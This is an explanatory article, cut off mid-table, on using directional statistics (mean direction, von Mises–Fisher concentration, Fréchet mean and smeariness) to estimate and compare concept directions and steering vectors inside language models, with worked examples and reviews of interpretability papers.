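# Statistical inference for concept directions in neural networks using directional statistics

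## What is a concept direction, and why treat it as a point on a sphere?

A concept direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) that researchers interpret as representing a concept inside a neural network, such as grammatical number, toxicity, or the refusal of harmful requests. They estimate it from the network's internal activity on example prompts and use it to detect the concept or to change what the network produces. Directional statistics is the branch of statistics for data that are unit vectors, which lie on a circle, a sphere, or a higher-dimensional sphere. It includes methods for averaging directions, quantifying the error of an average, and testing whether two groups of directions have the same mean. Interpretability researchers have mostly compared concept directions by cosine similarity and judged the results by rule of thumb, rather than using these methods.

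### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from the surrounding text. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation, and the space of all such vectors is activation space. Its dimension, d, is the number of coordinates in each activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with 32 layers and d = 4,096.

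The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. An early form came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" nearly matched the step from "man" to "woman", so one gender vector would account for both. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted three papers that used the phrase before 2022 and 612 by December 2025. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) stated the idea formally in terms of counterfactual pairs, which are roughly pairs that differ only in the concept. It also connected two uses of a direction, measurement (reading off how far the concept is present) and intervention (changing the activation so that the output changes).

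The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It is false, because some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form covers only some features, which is enough for a statistician if the concept being studied is one of them. Lee and colleagues insist that even this claim has no definite meaning until one specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In their example, linear classifiers applied to a network trained on the board game Othello told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

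### Three ways to extract a direction

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, study grammatical number with prompts such as "The boy", which calls for "is" or "has", and "The boys", which calls for "are" or "have". Suppose we have three matched pairs in that style: "The boy" and "The boys", "The father" and "The fathers", "The grandfather" and "The grandfathers". We run all six prompts through a model and record the activation at the last token of each at one fixed layer. Subtracting the singular activation from the plural one within each pair gives three activation differences. Real differences have thousands of coordinates, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we use an invented model whose activations have three coordinates and whose differences are (4, 2, 4), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 6, −6).

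The simplest method subtracts the mean activation of the singular prompts from the mean activation of the plural ones. With matched pairs, this equals the average of the activation differences, here (3, 3.33, −0.33). Scaling it to length one gives the difference-in-means direction, (0.67, 0.74, −0.07). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Contrastive Activation Addition, which applies the same method to many pairs at a single layer.

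A probe finds a direction by training a classifier. The researcher ignores the pairing, labels each of the six activations singular (0) or plural (1), and fits a logistic regression. For an activation h, the fitted probability of "plural" is σ(wᵀh + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit chooses w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. The coefficients w form the probe weight vector, and w divided by its length is the concept direction. With fewer prompts than coordinates, infinitely many w usually separate the two classes perfectly, so the result depends partly on the penalty the researcher puts on large weights. Even with ample data, the probe weight vector need not agree with the mean difference, because the fit also depends on how activations spread within each class.

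Principal component analysis finds the line along which data vary most. Linear Artificial Tomography, a 2023 method that *SwordBench* (2026) includes among its baselines, divides each activation difference by its length, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and takes the first principal component. For the three differences above, this gives the line through (0.71, 0.63, 0.32). We don't subtract their average first, because that would remove what they have in common. A principal component has no sign, so the same line can be described by (−0.71, −0.63, −0.32). The reason is easiest to see in a variant from the software package *EasySteer* (2025), which subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves two vectors of equal length and opposite direction, so the data look the same from either end of the line. *EasySteer* then chooses a sign by projecting the positive and negative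 activations onto the component and flipping it if the negatives score higher on average.

So the same prompts yield different directions depending on the method. In the example, both calculations are correct, but the principal component lies 23.5° from the difference-in-means direction.

Researchers may use a direction to steer a model by adding a multiple of a steering vector s to the activation a while the model generates text. This turns a into a + λs, where λ sets the strength. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs, each containing the same question once with the answer showing a behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and added it at layer 13 at every step of generation. With the plural vector, a successful intervention on "The boy" would make "are" more likely and "is" less likely. Researchers can also remove a concept by subtracting from a its component along a unit vector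 v, which leaves a − (vᵀa)v. This formula gives the same result for v and −v, so removal requires only a line, whereas addition also requires a sign and a length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a well-known study of refusal used one array of numbers for both operations. The study added the array at full length in one experiment, projected out its line in another, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are legitimate, but they concern different mathematical objects, so it is useful to know which object a statistical statement is about.

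### Why drop the length?

One reason to keep only the direction is the architecture. Many current models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, before each main block of computation. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that this step puts every activation on a sphere of radius √d (64 when d is 4,096), which a fixed rescaling of the coordinates then stretches into an ellipsoid. The block therefore does not receive the activation's original length. Experiments also provide some support. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that probes perform almost as well when given only normalised activations.

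These arguments apply to activations, but a concept direction comes from differences between activations, which no layer normalises. Two activations of equal length can be close together or far apart, and the distance between them could in principle carry information about the concept. The reasons for dropping the length of a difference are more practical. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that activation lengths grow quickly in the early layers and again near the output, so lengths from different layers are on different scales. The length of a difference also reflects whatever else changed between the two prompts. Finally, long differences dominate an average. In the example, the lengths are 6, 3 and 9, so "The grandfathers" contributes as much length as the other two pairs together.

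The same problem arose earlier in document retrieval. Sra (2016) notes in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* that normalising the vectors that represent texts removes a bias due to document length, and that cosine similarity then groups texts better than ordinary distance.

Dividing each activation difference by its length gives a unit difference, which is a point on the unit sphere. In the example, the unit differences are (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). A set of contrasting prompts therefore gives a scatter of points on the sphere. Nguyen and Leng (2025) build an estimator called SAND on this step in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. The step discards the lengths, which can carry information, since a difference may be long because the contrast was clear. Anyone who wants to steer the model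 must also choose a length again.

### Directions, axes and their means

For two unit vectors u and v, the cosine of the angle between them is the inner product uᵀv, the sum of the products of their coordinates. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. The cosine also determines the straight-line distance between the two points, whose square is 2 − 2uᵀv. The first two unit differences have cosine 8/9 and lie 27° apart; the first and third have cosine 0 and lie 90° apart. These calculations assume that the ordinary inner product is the right way to measure activation space. Yao and colleagues note that this assumption is not part of the linear representation hypothesis.

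Beran's *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres* (2025) distinguishes a direction, a single unit vector, from an axis, an unordered pair of opposite unit vectors, e and −e. A difference in means gives a direction, while a principal component is an axis until someone fixes its sign. Two axes are never more than 90° apart, and the absolute value of the cosine between their unit vectors measures how close they are. The mean of a set of axes is also defined differently from the mean of a set of directions. It is the leading eigenvector of the average of the matrices xxᵀ, where x is either unit vector of each axis. For the three unit differences, this is the principal component already found.

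Directions are averaged as unit vectors because averaging their angles can be misleading. In the standard example, the arithmetic mean of 1° and 359° is 180°, the opposite of the correct direction (Mardia, 2024, *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*). The mean vector is the sum of the unit vectors divided by their number n. Its direction is the sample mean direction, which estimates the true mean direction μ. Its length is the mean resultant length, written ρ for the population and R̄ for the sample.

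The average of the three unit differences is (5/9, 5/9, 1/9). Its length is √51/9, so R̄ = 0.79. Dividing by that length gives a mean direction of (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), which is 12.7° from the difference-in-means direction, entirely because the original differences have unequal lengths. The three unit differences make angles of 37.5°, 11.4° and 52.6° with the mean direction. The cosines of those angles are 0.79, 0.98 and 0.61, and their average is also 0.79. R̄ always equals the average cosine between the data and their mean direction, which is perhaps the most useful way to interpret it.

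R̄ is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they cancel out, in which case there is no mean direction. Beran defines the mean direction as the unit vector with the smallest average squared distance to the data. That smallest value is 2(1 − R̄), which measures spread and requires no assumption about the shape of the scatter.

### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

Some methods do assume a shape, and the usual choice is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the part on a sphere that the bell curve with equal spread in all directions plays in flat space. Its density at a unit vector x is

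f(x) = c(κ) exp(κ μᵀx),

where μ is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0 is the concentration. The density depends on x only through its cosine with μ, so the distribution has rotational symmetry: data spread equally in every direction around the mean. At κ = 0 it is uniform over the sphere. The constant that makes the total probability one is

c(κ) = κ^ν / ((2π)^(ν+1) I(ν, κ)), with ν = d/2 − 1,

and I(ν, κ) stands for the modified Bessel function of the first kind of order ν, a standard special function that software can evaluate.

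Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable, estimates μ by the sample mean direction. For κ it requires solving I(ν+1, κ)/I(ν, κ) = R̄, and that has no closed solution. Sra recommends an approximation that avoids Bessel functions altogether:

κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²)/(1 − R̄²).

The approximation comes from truncating a continued fraction for the ratio of Bessel functions and then correcting the result. It is accurate enough that one or two steps of Newton's method suffice when more precision is needed.

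With d = 4,096 and R̄ = 0.3, values of the kind that activation spaces produce, the formula gives κ ≈ 0.3 × 4,095.91/0.91, or about 1,350. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, that κ would mean extremely tight data, with points typically about 2° from the mean direction μ. In 4,096 dimensions, the points are much farther from μ, because R̄ is their average cosine with it, and a cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73°. Under the von Mises–Fisher distribution with these values, about 95% of points lie between 71° and 74° from μ, and practically none lie near it.

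The explanation is a contest between density and room. The density is highest at μ, and exceeds its value at 73° by a factor of about e^945. Yet the part of the sphere that lies at angle θ from μ has a size proportional to sin θ raised to the power d − 2, and with d in the thousands this is vanishingly small except near 90°. The most common angle is the one that maximises the product of the two, exp(κ cos θ) × (sin θ)^(d−2). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

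κ = (d − 2) cos θ/(1 − cos² θ),

which is very nearly the approximation above with cos θ in place of R̄. A concentration of 1,350 is thus what it takes to pull points from 90° in to 73° when there are 4,096 dimensions. In fewer dimensions the same κ pulls them much further.

| Dimension d | κ implied by R̄ = 0.3 | Typical angle from the mean when κ = 1,350 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 2° |
| 100 | 33 | 15° |
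| 768 | 253 | 41° |
| 4,096 | 1,350 | 73° |

The useful quantity is therefore κ relative to d. In high dimension, κ/d is close to R̄/(1 − R̄²), which is 0.33 here. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes that R̄ and κ give similar comparisons for sets of unit vectors of the same dimensionality. When two models have activations of different dimensions, comparing κ alone is close to meaningless, and R̄ is the safer number to report.

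Loose data can still be useful. Even when individual unit differences are 73° from μ, the average of enough of them can be close to μ in direction, because their departures from μ point different ways and largely cancel.

### From lava flows to activations

Directional statistics became a branch of statistics with R. A. Fisher's 1953 paper "Dispersion on a sphere". Carl Friedrich Gauss had developed the theory of errors for astronomers and surveyors, whose measurements were accurate enough that the small patch of sphere they covered could be treated as flat. Fisher asked what the theory would have looked like if the errors had been large. His example was J. Hospers's measurements of the magnetism preserved in Icelandic lava flows. As Mardia recounts, some of the lavas were magnetised along the earth's present field and others in the opposite direction, which suggested that the field had once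 reversed. Hospers's supervisor, S. K. Runcorn, wanted a proper test, and Fisher took out notes he had made before 1930.

Richard von Mises had studied the case of the circle in 1918, and the distribution is named after both him and Fisher, as *von Mises-Fisher distributions and their statistical divergence* (2022) explains. Geoffrey Watson, who found Fisher's paper hard to read, made the methods accessible in a series of papers starting in 1956. Much later, researchers used the distribution to cluster texts and gene-expression data, which Sra believes was its first high-dimensional application.

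Fisher's work on rock magnetism dealt with directions in three dimensions, whereas a researcher studying a neural network may have a few hundred prompts and 4,096 coordinates. The classical theory was not developed for such data, but the tasks are much the same. The researcher needs to average unit differences into one concept direction, estimate how far that average may lie from the direction that unlimited prompts would give, and decide whether two concepts share a direction or only have similar estimates.

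## How should concept directions be averaged?

The difference-in-means direction, the mean direction and the principal component are three ways to average the activation differences in the grammatical-number example, (4, 2, 4), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 6, −6). A fourth is the Fréchet mean, which is common in the statistics of curved spaces. The four averages vary in how much weight they give to long differences and to outliers (pairs whose differences point well away from the rest).

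### Four averages of the same data

Let dᵢ be the i-th activation difference, ℓᵢ its length and xᵢ = dᵢ/ℓᵢ the unit difference. Let v be a candidate concept direction and θᵢ the angle between v and xᵢ. Double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two averages have explicit formulas:

difference-in-means direction = Σdᵢ / ‖Σdᵢ‖

mean direction = Σxᵢ / ‖Σxᵢ‖

The third is the principal component of the unit differences, which is the leading eigenvector of their uncentred scatter matrix, (1/n)Σxᵢxᵢᵀ. The fourth, the Fréchet mean, is the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared arc distance to the data, and it has no closed-form formula.

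Each average minimises some measure of distance to the data. All of them are weighted sums of the unit differences, rescaled to length one, and they differ only in their weights.

| Average | Minimises the sum of | Weight on xᵢ | Result in the example | Angles to the three differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means direction | squared straight-line distances, each times ℓᵢ | ℓᵢ | (0.67, 0.74, −0.07) | 50.0°, 23.9°, 40.0° |
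| Mean direction | squared straight-line distances | 1 | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 37.5°, 11.4°, 52.6° |
| Leading axis | squared sines of θᵢ | cos θᵢ | ±(0.71, 0.63, 0.32) | 26.7°, 3.2°, 63.5° |
| Fréchet mean | squared angles θᵢ² | θᵢ/sin θᵢ | (0.70, 0.71, 0.12) | 38.9°, 12.9°, 51.2° |

The third difference is the longest and also the outlier, so the methods give different directions depending on how heavily they weight it. The difference-in-means direction gives it half of the total weight and lies within 40° of it. The leading axis gives it a weight of 0.45, against 0.89 and 1.00 for the other two, and lies farthest from it. The Fréchet mean weights it slightly more than the others (1.15 against 1.08 and 1.01), so it lies 1.5° from the mean direction, toward the outlier.

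If a formatting error had made the third difference ten times as long, the difference-in-means direction would lie within 6° of it, and the other three averages would not change. Normalising limits how much any one pair can change the mean direction. Replacing one of 100 unit differences shifts their average vector by at most 0.02, which turns the mean direction by less than 4° if R̄ is 0.3. However, normalising also gives equal weight to pairs that the model hardly reacted to, whose short differences are mostly noise.

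Normalising matters even more for the leading axis. Building the scatter matrix from the raw differences changes the weights to ℓᵢ² cos θᵢ and moves the axis in the example to (0.39, 0.70, −0.60). That is 5° from the longest difference, so the axis nearly matches the direction of a single pair.

The four averages also fail under different conditions. The first two don't exist when the vectors they add up cancel exactly. The Fréchet mean may not be unique. For two opposite points, every point halfway between them is a minimiser. The leading axis requires the scatter matrix to have a single largest eigenvalue, as Beran points out. Two perpendicular unit differences don't meet this condition, because every line in their plane fits them equally well, although their mean direction is well defined, at 45° to each. The axis has no sign, so reversing any of the differences doesn't change it. This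 is useful if the labels "positive" and "negative" are unreliable, but otherwise it discards information the researcher already had.

In thousands of dimensions, the mean direction, the leading axis (once it has a sign) and the Fréchet mean often nearly coincide, because nearly all points of a von Mises–Fisher distribution then lie at the same angle from μ and so get equal weights. A large disagreement between these three averages therefore suggests that some pairs agree with one another much better than with the rest.

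### The maximum-likelihood argument for the mean direction

A von Mises–Fisher model gives the mean direction a justification beyond robustness. For n independent unit differences, the logarithm of the likelihood is

n log c(κ) + κ vᵀ(Σxᵢ).

Only the second term depends on v. The inner product of a unit vector v with the fixed sum S = Σxᵢ is ‖S‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when v points along S. The most likely v is therefore the mean direction, S/‖S‖, whatever the concentration κ.

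The argument assumes that every pair has the same concentration. If pair i has its own κᵢ, the second term becomes vᵀ(Σκᵢxᵢ), and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the rescaled weighted sum Σκᵢxᵢ. If κᵢ is also proportional to the length ℓᵢ, this sum is proportional to Σℓᵢxᵢ = Σdᵢ, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the difference-in-means direction. The plain mean is also the maximum-likelihood estimate if the raw differences are normally distributed around a fixed vector with equal spread in all directions.

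So likelihood alone doesn't settle whether to normalise. What matters is whether long differences point more reliably towards the concept than short ones, and a researcher can check this by computing each unit difference's cosine with the mean direction of the others, then comparing the long half of the pairs with the short half. If the cosines are about equal, weighting by length wastes data. The loss is easy to compute when the errors of different pairs are independent, because the weighted average is then as accurate as an unweighted one from

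(Σℓᵢ)² / Σℓᵢ² = n/(1 + V²)

pairs, where V is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. With V = 0.3, the waste is about 8% of the sample. Lengths that vary by a factor of ten would be another matter.

### SAND

Nguyen and Leng based their estimator SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences) on the likelihood argument. They wanted to extend the formal theory of Park, Choe and Veitch so that it no longer depended on pairs of single words. A pair such as "king" and "queen" is ambiguous because it could stand for gender, words beginning with k and q, or neighbouring playing cards. A concept such as truthfulness has no such pair, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue.

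Their derivation has four steps. They posit a "canonical" space in which a concept is a unit vector, and an invertible map Ψ that takes activations into it. They assume that the activation differences, once mapped by Ψ and normalised, follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the concept. Maximum likelihood then gives the rescaled sum of the vectors Ψdᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖. Finally they map this sum back with the inverse of Ψ, which undoes Ψ in each numerator and leaves it in the denominator:

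concept direction ∝ Σ dᵢ/‖Ψdᵢ‖.

The map therefore affects only the length by which the method divides each difference. In the Euclidean version, SAND-e, Ψ does nothing and the estimate is the mean direction. In the whitened version, SAND-w, Ψ is the square root of the covariance matrix of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that stand for the entries of its vocabulary. To compute it, one subtracts the average embedding from every row of the embedding matrix, multiplies the result by each difference and divides the difference by the length of the product. The extra cost is one matrix multiplication. (Which inner product suits activation space is a larger question than the choice of these divisors.)

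The two versions of SAND gave almost the same directions in LLaMA-2 7B and 13B Chat. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the embedding matrix, whose singular values lie in a narrow range, so it stretches all differences by similar factors. For two concepts, truthfulness (from six question-and-answer examples) and utility (from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios), they compared both versions with the plain mean difference and a principal component. The two versions and the mean difference agreed with one another much more closely than any of them agreed with the principal component, especially from the middle layers onwards.

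Nguyen and Leng suggest that SAND-e and the mean difference agree because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to crowd into a narrow cone. This is doubtful. What the activations have in common largely disappears when one subtracts one from another, and the cone in question is a cone of activations. A duller explanation is available. If the lengths have relative spread V and are unrelated to direction, and the unit differences have mean resultant length ρ, then in high dimension the squared cosine between the two averages is about

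[ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n] / [ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(1 + V²)/n].

With ρ = 0.3 and V = 0.3, the cosine is 0.97 for six pairs and above 0.999 for 1,000 pairs. Moderately equal lengths are enough to produce the agreement.

Nguyen and Leng's main test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with tempting false answers. They replaced the principal component in Linear Artificial Tomography with SAND and extracted a truthfulness direction from the six examples. They then chose a layer using a validation set and used the direction to pick answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results from their own reruns of the principal-component method.

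| Model | Principal component, as first published | Principal component, rerun | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 58.2 | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 54.2 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 69.8 | 69.4 | 71.1 |

SAND gains between 1.3 and 2.0 points over the published scores and a little under 2 points over the reruns. Both methods score far higher than asking the models directly, which yields 30 to 36% in the standard format. SAND's scores have a standard error of 0.0 over 15 trials because the trials differed only in the order of the answer choices within the six examples, which cannot change SAND's direction. Six other examples might have given different scores, and the trials don't measure how large that difference would be.

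Results on five other question sets, with the LLaMA-2 Base models, are more mixed. The largest gain was on OpenBookQA with the 70B model, from 62.5 to 71.5%, but the rerun of the principal-component method reached 66.4%, which reduces the gain to 5.1 points. On CommonsenseQA, the same model scored 75.3% with both SAND and the rerun, and 78.5% when prompted with a few worked examples. Nguyen and Leng dropped two comparisons on the reading test RACE because their reruns fell too far from the published numbers.

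In the steering experiment, Nguyen and Leng took 15 sentence openings that LLaMA-2 7B Base was most likely to continue with "king" and added a concept direction at the last layer. The SAND direction for male to female raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king", and the SAND direction for lowercase to uppercase raised the probability of "King" relative to "king". The corresponding principal components lowered both relative probabilities, as one would expect if their signs were badly chosen. Reversing the two vectors would correct both errors. A sign change wouldn't correct a third error, in which the French-to-Spanish component pushed the model towards uppercase when it should have had no effect on these words.

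None of these experiments isolates the effect of normalising. Every benchmark compared SAND with a principal component, and SAND's direction nearly matches the plain mean difference, so the mean difference would probably have beaten the principal component by about as much. Nguyen and Leng cite earlier results in which the mean difference came first in two of three tests of a utility direction. The benchmark tables also list a single SAND score per model without identifying which version of SAND was used. The SAND results are good evidence for averaging differences rather than extracting their leading axis, and SAND supplies a model under which the average is optimal. Whether to divide the differences by their lengths before averaging remains an open question, at least for data like these.

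### The Fréchet mean and its iteration

The Fréchet mean is the natural choice when distance is measured along the surface of the sphere. It has no closed-form formula, so it has to be found numerically. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *SphereVAD* and apply it to the internal features of a multimodal language model to detect unusual events in surveillance video.

The search starts from the mean direction, v. From there it draws an arrow to each data point along the flat plane that touches the sphere at v. The arrow to x points the way one would set off to walk to x, and its length is the angle θ:

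arrow = (θ/sin θ)(x − v cos θ).

The procedure averages these arrows into a single arrow g. It then walks from v along the sphere, in the direction of g and for a distance ‖g‖, which leads to the new point

v cos‖g‖ + (g/‖g‖) sin‖g‖.

It repeats both steps until the average arrow is negligibly short. In the grammatical-number example, the first average arrow is 1.5° long and the second about 0.02°, so two steps are enough.

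If all the data lie inside a cap of radius less than 90°, the Fréchet mean is unique and the iteration converges to it. Huang and colleagues' features were well within this limit, all lying within about 15° of a common centre, and the procedure finished within three steps. The mean direction would have given practically the same answer on data that tight, so the choice between the two matters more when the data are more spread out.

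### Smeariness

The error of an ordinary average of n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The error of the Fréchet mean on a sphere can shrink much more slowly. In *A Smeary Central Limit Theorem for Manifolds*, Eltzner and Huckemann (2018) constructed a distribution on spheres of dimension two or higher for which the error shrinks only as n to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They call such a mean smeary. Their distribution places a specific share of the probability exactly at the north pole and spreads the rest evenly over the southern hemisphere.

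The cause lies in the shape of the function that the Fréchet mean minimises. If the average squared distance rises steeply as one moves away from μ, a little sampling noise can't shift the minimum far. If the function is nearly flat around μ, the same noise can shift it a long way. For distributions with rotational symmetry, the steepness relative to that in flat space is

h = E[1/(d − 1) + ((d − 2)/(d − 1)) θ cot θ],

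where E stands for the average over the distribution and θ for the angle of a data point from μ. This follows from a calculation by Eltzner, Hundrieser and Huckemann (2021), in *Finite Sample Smeariness on Spheres*. In flat space h would be 1. On the sphere, θ cot θ is always below 1, reaches zero at 90° and turns negative beyond. Points more than 90° from μ thus hollow out the minimum from below, and if h reaches zero, the usual 1/√n law fails.

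Exact smeariness requires a coincidence, but in simulations with up to a million data points, Eltzner and Huckemann found that distributions close to the critical one behave as if they were smeary until the sample is very large. They also found that the problem grows with dimension. Eltzner (2020), in *Geometrical Smeariness*, showed that smeariness can occur without any data near the point opposite μ. In high dimension, it is enough for some of the data to lie slightly more than 90° from μ, and Eltzner's bound on the excess, 16/(π(d − 4)) radians, is 0.07° when d is 4,096. The proof covers local minima, and numerical calculations suggest that these are also global minima.

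To compare the Fréchet mean with the mean direction, suppose 80% of the unit differences lie 80° from μ and 20% lie 110° from it, with each group spread equally in every direction around μ. Suppose also that d is large enough for the terms with 1/(d − 1) to be negligible. For large n, the typical error of the Fréchet mean in radians is √E[θ²]/(h√n). The average squared angle is 0.8 × 1.95 + 0.2 × 3.69 = 2.30, and its square root is 1.52. The steepness h is 0.8 × 0.246 − 0.2 × 0.699 = 0.057, so the error is 1.52/0.057 ≈ 26.5, divided by √n.

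The corresponding formula for the mean direction is √E[sin²θ]/(ρ√n). The numerator is 0.976 and ρ is 0.8 × 0.174 − 0.2 × 0.342 = 0.0705, so the error is 13.8/√n radians. With 10,000 pairs, the typical errors are about 15° for the Fréchet mean and 8° for the mean direction. Reducing the error to 5° takes about 92,000 pairs for the Fréchet mean and 25,000 for the mean direction.

The Fréchet mean does even worse relative to the mean direction as the stray group grows. At 26%, the steepness h reaches zero and the Fréchet mean is smeary. Slightly above that, μ is no longer a minimum, and the Fréchet mean estimates a different direction. The mean direction still points at μ until the stray group reaches 34%, where ρ becomes zero. It remains correct with a larger stray group because it gives every point weight 1, whereas the Fréchet mean gives a point at angle θ from μ a weight of θ/sin θ, which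 is 1.6 at 90°, 2.0 at 110° and 17 at 170°.

Eltzner and colleagues prove that for every rotationally symmetric distribution, the Fréchet mean's error is larger than the spread of the arrows suggests. But this doesn't always make it a worse estimate than the mean direction. When all points lie at the same angle θ from μ, both have an error of tan θ/√n. A calculation of uncertainty that treats the arrows as ordinary flat data still understates that error. With all points at 73°, it understates the variance by a factor of more than 6. In the example with two groups, it would give an error of 1.5/√n when the actual error is 26.5/√n.

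Smeariness also occurs in real data. Eltzner examined 151 sets of positions of the earth's magnetic north pole around the times when the field reversed, and found it in 17 of them. When Eltzner and colleagues compared the wind directions measured at Basel in 2018 and 2020, a standard test that ignores smeariness gave a p-value of 0.019, while a resampling test that allows for it gave 0.21. These data lie on an ordinary sphere or a circle, and nobody seems to have looked for smeariness in unit differences from a language model. But in a pair more than 90° from the mean, the concept appears reversed, and we should expect some such pairs when R̄ is around 0.1 or less. I can see little reason to prefer the Fréchet mean for concept directions.

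The mean direction has a formula, is supported by a likelihood argument, and has a smaller error when the two methods disagree. Backward pairs are also worth examining separately, because they come from uneven data rather than ordinary scatter. Under an exact von Mises–Fisher distribution with d = 4,096, practically no points would lie more than 90° from the mean direction, even with an R̄ of 0.1.

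### Averaging across datasets, seeds and templates

Researchers often want to combine several estimates of one concept direction from different datasets, random seeds or prompt templates. They can do so only within one model and one layer, because the coordinates of two separately trained models don't correspond. If the estimates are principal components, researchers have to align their signs before averaging, or compute a leading axis instead, because vectors with opposite signs may cancel.

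*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weight vectors of 1,000 probes for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird". GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept, and each probe was trained on a random subset with 1,000 examples of each kind. The probes' weight vectors had pairwise cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. For many unit vectors, R̄ is close to the square root of their average pairwise cosine, so a typical probe lay about 23° from the average.

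Averaging removes that 23° of variation, which comes from the choice of subset. It can't remove errors that all the subsets share because they were drawn from the same 10,000 texts by the same author. The thousand probes are therefore not independent estimates, and the natural comparison is with one probe trained on all the texts. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering Llama-2 7B Chat from angry towards joyful film reviews, with GPT-4o as the judge. At its best steering strength, an average of vectors sampled close to the mean of the probes scored 2.98 for joyfulness, compared with 3.02 for the single probe and 1.80 for the mean difference. The average produced more fluent text than the single probe at that strength, scoring 4.9 against 5.9 on a scale where lower is better.

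These gaps may be mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues also averaged vectors sampled over wider ranges around the same mean. If the sampling was symmetric, those averages should be nearly identical, yet their best joyfulness scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.98. The mean difference's shortfall is larger than this spread, but the evidence for it comes from a single task.

The choice of weights becomes important when the datasets are independent. Let r be the cosine between a dataset's estimate and the true direction, so that r² is the estimate's reliability. If all the datasets share one true direction, maximum likelihood weights each estimate by its concentration, which in high dimension is proportional to r/(1 − r²). For example, if one dataset has r = 0.9 and another has r = 0.5, the weights are 4.74 and 0.67, or about 7 to 1, and the combined estimate has a cosine of 0.91 with the true direction.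 Equal weights would give 0.82, which is lower than the 0.9 from the better dataset alone.

A third option is to pool all the unit differences into one average, which implicitly weights each dataset by its number of pairs times its R̄. Huang and colleagues observed the same tendency in the Fréchet mean of two pooled groups, which lies between the two group means but closer to that of the larger or tighter group. They had about 2,000 synthetic images and up to 97,396 real video clips, with mean directions about 5° apart. If both groups are equally tight, the pooled mean lies about 0.1° from the mean of the real clips, so the synthetic images barely affect it.

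That is fine if the 5° is an error, but less so if it is a real difference. Precision weighting assumes that the datasets disagree only through sampling noise. If each dataset has a slightly different true direction, a huge dataset estimates its own direction very precisely, and precision weighting makes the average depend almost entirely on that dataset. To get a direction that carries over to new templates, it is better to use equal weights or the usual compromise in meta-analysis, which weights each estimate by the inverse of its sampling variance plus the variance between datasets. As the datasets grow, the between-dataset variance dominates and the weights approach equality.

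An average can also hide two distinct directions. If two equally large and equally tight groups have mean directions an angle α apart, the overall mean direction lies halfway between them, and the overall R̄ is the groups' own R̄ times cos(α/2). For groups 60° apart, this factor is 0.87, so an R̄ of 0.30 within each group becomes 0.26 overall. A single, slightly looser group could give the same value, but here the average is 30° away from both groups' mean directions. Pairwise cosines are more revealing because they average 0.09 for two unit differences from the same group and only 0.045 for two from different groups. A second large eigenvalue of the scatter matrix is another warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require knowing in advance which pair belongs to which group.

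At 180° the factor is zero and the mean direction is undefined. Hospers's lavas were close to this case. The two groups shared an axis, so the leading eigenvector would have recovered the axis of the field even where the mean direction failed. But only separate averages for the two groups could show that the field had reversed.

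## How close is an estimated direction to the true one?

The true direction μ is the one that unlimited prompts from the same source would give. A researcher with n pairs can only estimate it. The typical angle between the estimate and μ depends on n and on the mean resultant length ρ of the unit differences, and hardly at all on the dimension of activation space.

### The error formula

Each unit difference has a part along μ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along μ is the difference's cosine with μ, which averages about ρ. The perpendicular parts each have a squared length of about 1 − ρ², and their mean over unlimited prompts is zero. Averaging n independent vectors with mean zero divides their expected squared length by n, because the dot product of any two of them is zero on average. The perpendicular part of the average difference therefore has a squared length of about (1 −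 ρ²)/n.

The average vector is then the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are ρ and √((1 − ρ²)/n). Its cosine with μ is

cos(estimate, truth) ≈ ρ/√(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n) = 1/√(1 + (1 − ρ²)/(nρ²)).

| Pairs n | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
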